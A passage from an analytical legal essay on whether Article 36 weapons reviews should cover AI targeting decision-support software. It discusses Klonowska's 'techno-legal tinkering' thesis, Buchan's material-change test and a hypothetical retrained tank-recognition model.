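American forces may still review such programs under other policies. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, a post about the US Army's use of AI in returning artillery fire, assumes that the Maven Smart System and two other programs were lawfully developed under Pentagon policy and review processes. It therefore does not consider whether they are lawful weapons, and its assumption is not evidence that a review took place. In any case, American policy is weak evidence of what a treaty means when the United States has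 not joined it.

The practice of the parties is more relevant, but it varies. Denmark's 2016 military manual, as Buchan quotes it, requires reviews of "all weapons, weapons systems and delivery systems". A program that sends names to an analyst does not fit easily into any of these categories. The Netherlands and Switzerland left the question open in their 2017 paper. Australia's 2024 guide is easier to reconcile with Klonowska's view, because its title covers means and methods as well as weapons. The guide also lets a reviewer approve any of the three subject to conditions on its use, which would suit software whose lawfulness depends on how carefully people check its output. These documents do not yet amount to a common understanding among the parties that they must review targeting software.

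The disagreement matters most for software that is not connected to a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that connect a decision-support system to fire controls, so that it can automatically cue a weapon for the operator. Most states would probably review such a system as part of the weapon. But if they do not review separate programs, an army could avoid scrutiny by having a person transfer the same recommendation from one screen to another. According to Klonowska, the drafters of Article 36 wanted to prevent this kind of evasion.

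States have also lacked an obvious place to settle the question. More than three years after Klonowska complained of this, Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to decision-support systems, although the UN General Assembly and a series of international summits had taken up military AI more broadly. They set out three options: adding decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, creating a separate process, or giving them no special treatment. Participants in the existing talks have years of expertise on human control, but their mandate is limited to autonomous weapons and they have mostly avoided focusing on AI as such. A separate process could cover more, but it would take time and might produce contradictory rules. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process.

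Guyot and Moyes (2026) wrote *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* for Article 36, an advocacy group that shares its name with the provision. They call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until new international rules are in place. A legal review could not impose such a halt, because it applies existing law to one system at a time. Even a state that accepted Klonowska's whole argument could review a program like Lavender, approve it with conditions and continue to use it.

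## Reviewing software that keeps changing, and Klonowska's later work

In her 2022 blog post, Klonowska repeatedly asks states to review decision-support systems "before deployment or use". If Article 36 covers these systems, a review at that stage can help because engineers can still fix the problems the reviewer finds. The developers of Athena AI, an Australian decision-support tool, prepared for an Article 36 review while building it. According to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), they worked with an outside organisation, International Weapons Review, to make the tool comply with the Australian forces' targeting procedures.

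The harder problem is how to handle changes made after approval. A rifle will be much the same a year after it passes review, but by then engineers may have changed a targeting program dozens of times. The blog post does not say whether any of those changes would need another review.

### Why the software is hard to review

Buchan lists four technical difficulties in reviewing AI, all of which affect systems that recommend targets. One is opacity. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network produces a particular result, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". If a program proposes names and nine out of ten turn out to be militants, it may have detected something that militants do, or it may select people from the district where most of the militants in its training data lived. In the second case, its accuracy could collapse when the army uses it in another city.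 A reviewer who cannot find out how the program works can at least insist on tests in several places.

Training data can also be incomplete, biased or artificially generated, which makes a system unpredictable in unfamiliar surroundings. For software that identifies people, somebody must also decide which people in the data to label as militants. In a 2024 post summarised by the Asser Institute (2024), Klonowska pointed out that the designers of such systems determine who can count as a "Hamas operative". A reviewer who tests the software against the army's own list of operatives measures only how well it matches that list, which may be wrong.

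Some systems continue to learn during use and may start to behave in ways that did not appear in testing. A targeting program that learns from its users' decisions also learns from their mistakes. In *The calls for 'human judgement' in AI warfare*, an April 2025 Asser Institute interview, Klonowska gave the example of a user who is unsure about a recommendation and flags it as flawed. If the recommendation was correct, the error can then spread through the system. Hasty approvals could do similar damage by reinforcing incorrect recommendations.

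The last difficulty Buchan raises is interference by an enemy, who might hack the software or disguise a school bus so that the software takes it for a military transport. An analyst watching the video might see children getting off the bus, but one who receives only coordinates would not. The reviewer therefore needs to examine what the software shows its users as well as how often it is wrong, but can test only for tricks that somebody has already thought of.

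Buchan expects technical experts to convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defensive use or stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If these limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the system. Requiring human control would add little for decision-support systems, since a person already takes the final decision. The reviewer would have to specify what that person must check, and how.

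### When a changed system counts as new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods. Buchan thinks a material change makes an existing system new, and reviewers must judge case by case whether a change is material. A state that modifies its network-defence software so that it can also attack enemy networks must review the software again. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel does not require a new review.

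He rejects the view that states must continuously review AI systems throughout their life. He cites Australia's 2024 guide and the article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders as examples of that view. Under the guide, the review of an autonomous weapon will extend "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". An older instruction from the Australian Department of Defence required a review only of "new or materially modified" weapons, means and methods.

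The guide and the article are not entirely independent authorities. Damian Copeland, who co-wrote the article, is also a colonel in charge of operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force. He and Lauren Sanders had already argued in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that the ICRC's traditional method was not enough for autonomous weapons, and that reviewers would need to take more part in studying and developing the weapon.

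In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Copeland later described how life-cycle review could work. At the start, lawyers tell the designers what the state's legal obligations are. Before the weapon's first use in armed conflict, they determine whether it is lawful. Once it is in service, they monitor whether it remains lawful.

Copeland would also add a "functional review" of the software to the traditional steps. In a traditional review, reviewers do not normally consider whether a weapon's user will comply with the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants or on avoiding excessive harm. When software performs part of the targeting, Copeland wants the reviewer to test whether it can do so lawfully in realistic scenarios, with different terrain, weather and tactics. In March 2024 he wrote that the Australian forces would try this over the next 12 to 24 months.

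Australia's current policy is less definite than its guide. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires staff to seek legal advice as early as possible on "whether and at what stage/s" an Article 36 review is necessary. This allows for several reviews but does not require them. The instruction also concerns AI "in a weapon system", and the guide's passage on life-cycle review is about autonomous weapons. Neither passage commits Australia to repeated reviews of a separate program that only advises analysts, although the technical reasons for repeating reviews apply to such a program too.

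### A target-recognition model retrained in the field

A hypothetical program examines drone video and draws a box around anything it identifies as a tank. Analysts then decide whether to pass on the location for attack. In tests for the legal review, the program marked 95 per cent of tanks and, by mistake, 2 per cent of civilian lorries. If 20 tanks and 200 lorries pass the drone in a day, the analysts will see 19 boxes around tanks and four around lorries. The reviewer approved the program on condition that an analyst checks every box.

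The enemy then covers its tanks with tyres, and the software finds only five of the 20. Engineers retrain it overnight on pictures of covered tanks, and the next day it finds 19 again. But it now also tends to mistake loads of tyres for tanks, and many lorries in the area carry scrap, so it marks 10 per cent of the lorries as tanks. The analysts see 19 boxes around tanks and 20 around lorries. The screen looks the same as before, but more than half the boxes are now wrong, compared with about one in six earlier.

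The numbers and the lorries are invented, but the tyres come from a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at an American symposium in May 2025. Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe it in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series*. They were concerned with autonomous weapons, which armies may need to update within hours when an enemy changes its methods of deception.

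Under Buchan's test, the answer depends on what "material" means. On the better reading, a change is material if it could have altered the reviewer's decision or the conditions attached to it. A state could argue that nothing material has changed, because Buchan's examples concern what a system does and the retrained software still does the same job. That would be a poor reading of the test, because the reviewer relied on the error rate when approving the software, and the share of lorries it marks has risen fivefold.

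Other formulations lead to different results. The British Ministry of Defence promised in 2016 to review a system again after any change in its use or capability, which would cover software that can now recognise disguised tanks. Under the US Army regulation that McKee and Colclough describe, the original legal opinion is no longer valid if soldiers substantially change a system's intended use or anticipated effects. Here the intended use is the same, and the extra lorries will not be among the anticipated effects until someone counts them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes the simplest rule, under which any update or retraining that changes the system's behaviour should trigger the duty again, because the reviewed system is no longer the one in use.

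All of these rules except the last require someone to find out how much the software's behaviour has changed, and the size of the edit is a poor guide to that. The engineers have to test the new version on lorries as well as tanks. Applying Buchan's test therefore requires much of the monitoring that Copeland wants, even if Article 36 does not require a full legal review after every change.

Monitoring would also help when the software stays the same but the battlefield changes. If civilians begin to flee in long convoys that resemble military columns, the error rate may rise, yet the material-change test would not require a new review. Buchan accepts that a state must review an unmodified weapon again if the state's legal obligations change. It is hard to see why a change in battlefield conditions should not also require a new review.

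Speed is a problem for life-cycle review. McKee and Colclough think the US Army's centralised process cannot keep up with changes at the front. One of their suggestions is that headquarters review the basic system and leave modifications to lawyers in the theatre of operations. They also want the Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new review. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), recommend Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools alongside operational planning.

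The original approval of the tank software could include a limit. If a new version marks more than, say, 3 per cent of lorries in a standard set of test pictures, the army cannot use it until a lawyer has examined the results. The lawyer's check might take hours rather than months. But the test would catch the fault only if the pictures included lorries loaded with tyres, and nobody had any reason to include such lorries before the enemy changed its tactics.

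### "Techno-legal tinkering" and "reasonable reliance"

Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, deals with this kind of constant modification. She defended it at the University of Amsterdam on 18 March 2026. The university has embargoed the full text until March 2028, so this account of its findings relies on the public summary, the table of contents and her interviews.

Klonowska combined doctrinal analysis (interpreting legal rules and texts) with interviews. She lists 16, conducted between January 2022 and August 2024, mostly with Dutch and American military practitioners, including the commander of Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that works with unmanned systems and AI. She also interviewed a Dutch research scientist and NATO staff. Interviews can reveal problems that legal texts do not mention, but 16 are too few to show how common those problems are.

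"Techno-legal tinkering" is her term for the continual modifying, retraining and fine-tuning of AI models, which she argues also shapes legal norms. Developers have to tinker because training data rarely match battlefield conditions, and some software engineers already work near the front to keep systems running. Klonowska thinks the promise of gradual improvement makes it easy to overlook a system's flaws. Each repair can also introduce new uncertainty, and as armies get used to this, commanders' ideas of what is reasonable in an attack may change. If she is right, a reviewer who sees only the latest update could miss a slow decline in standards.

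Her chapter on dashboards raises another difficulty. Task Force 59 used displays meant to combine many streams of data on one screen, but the underlying systems came from numerous private companies. A reviewer would have to decide whether to examine each program separately or the whole combination. An update by one supplier might alter the information that another supplier's program receives, even if the second program has not changed.

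Klonowska warns that armed forces cannot translate confidence scores directly into legal doubt. In the interview with the Asser Institute, she explained that a lawyer may use "confidence" to mean being almost sure that forces may lawfully attack a target, whereas the software's score only estimates the likelihood that an object is, for example, a tank. A high score does not show whether the tank's crew is trying to surrender. Scores are also a weak basis for a condition in a legal review, such as a rule that analysts may act only on scores above 90, because the same score may go with a different error rate after retraining.

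Klonowska proposes "reasonable reliance" as a standard for commanders. They should question whether it is reasonable to depend on an AI system in the particular situation, and treat managing its uncertainties as part of their job. The obstacles listed in her chapter headings include the pace of operations and legal disincentives to reject the AI's recommendations.

This gives commanders some of the work that a reviewer cannot finish in advance, but they still need information from the review. A commander who knows that engineers retrained the tank software last night can ask how it performed on lorries, while one who knows only that the army approved it has little reason to doubt it. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting on autonomous weapons, whose report Buchan quotes, similarly wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions for which a reviewer had approved a system. They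 thought this would also help users recognise when the system needed another review.

### What Klonowska now says about legal reviews

The thesis's table of contents lists no section on Article 36. Its main legal chapter covers international regulatory efforts and the targeting rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality. Klonowska may still hold her earlier view, since a thesis about how armed forces use these systems could reasonably focus on the rules for using them.

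In 2023, she and Taylor Woodcock discussed what the review duty means for decision-support systems on Law and the Future of War's podcast *Legal Review of AWS*. The reading list for her episode of Völkerrechtsblog's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems* (2025) still included her Article 36 article. Its inclusion is weak evidence of her current opinion, and neither her April 2025 interview nor one from March 2026 mentions Article 36.

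Both interviews are still relevant to her original proposal. In the first, she rejected the idea that checking an AI system's reliability makes it unnecessary to know how the system reaches its recommendations. She said that developers train systems on new data and enemies change their tactics, so good past performance does not rule out future risk. This is also an objection to relying on a single legal review before deployment.

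She went further in 2026, telling the University of Amsterdam that "updated AI systems usually cannot be adequately tested" and that a small change to the code can have big consequences. She did not say whether the main obstacle is time, a lack of suitable data, or something that no amount of testing could overcome. If the obstacle is time, an army could keep using the approved version until it has tested the new one, but without suitable data a second review may be little more than a guess.

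If anything, the remark makes the risk look greater, so it does not weaken her case for including decision-support systems in Article 36. But it casts doubt on how much protection a review before deployment can provide. A state must determine whether using the system would be lawful, and it may be unable to do so without adequate tests. On Buchan's approach, the reviewer would then have to impose strict limits or refuse approval.

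Refusing all updates would not solve the problem either, because Klonowska considers tinkering necessary, and the unmodified tank software finds only a quarter of the disguised tanks. A state could instead approve one version at a time and let the approval lapse whenever engineers replace that version. If she is right about testing, many later versions would have no valid approval. An army at war might well use them anyway, since by her account armed forces already use many AI applications before anyone has properly tested them.
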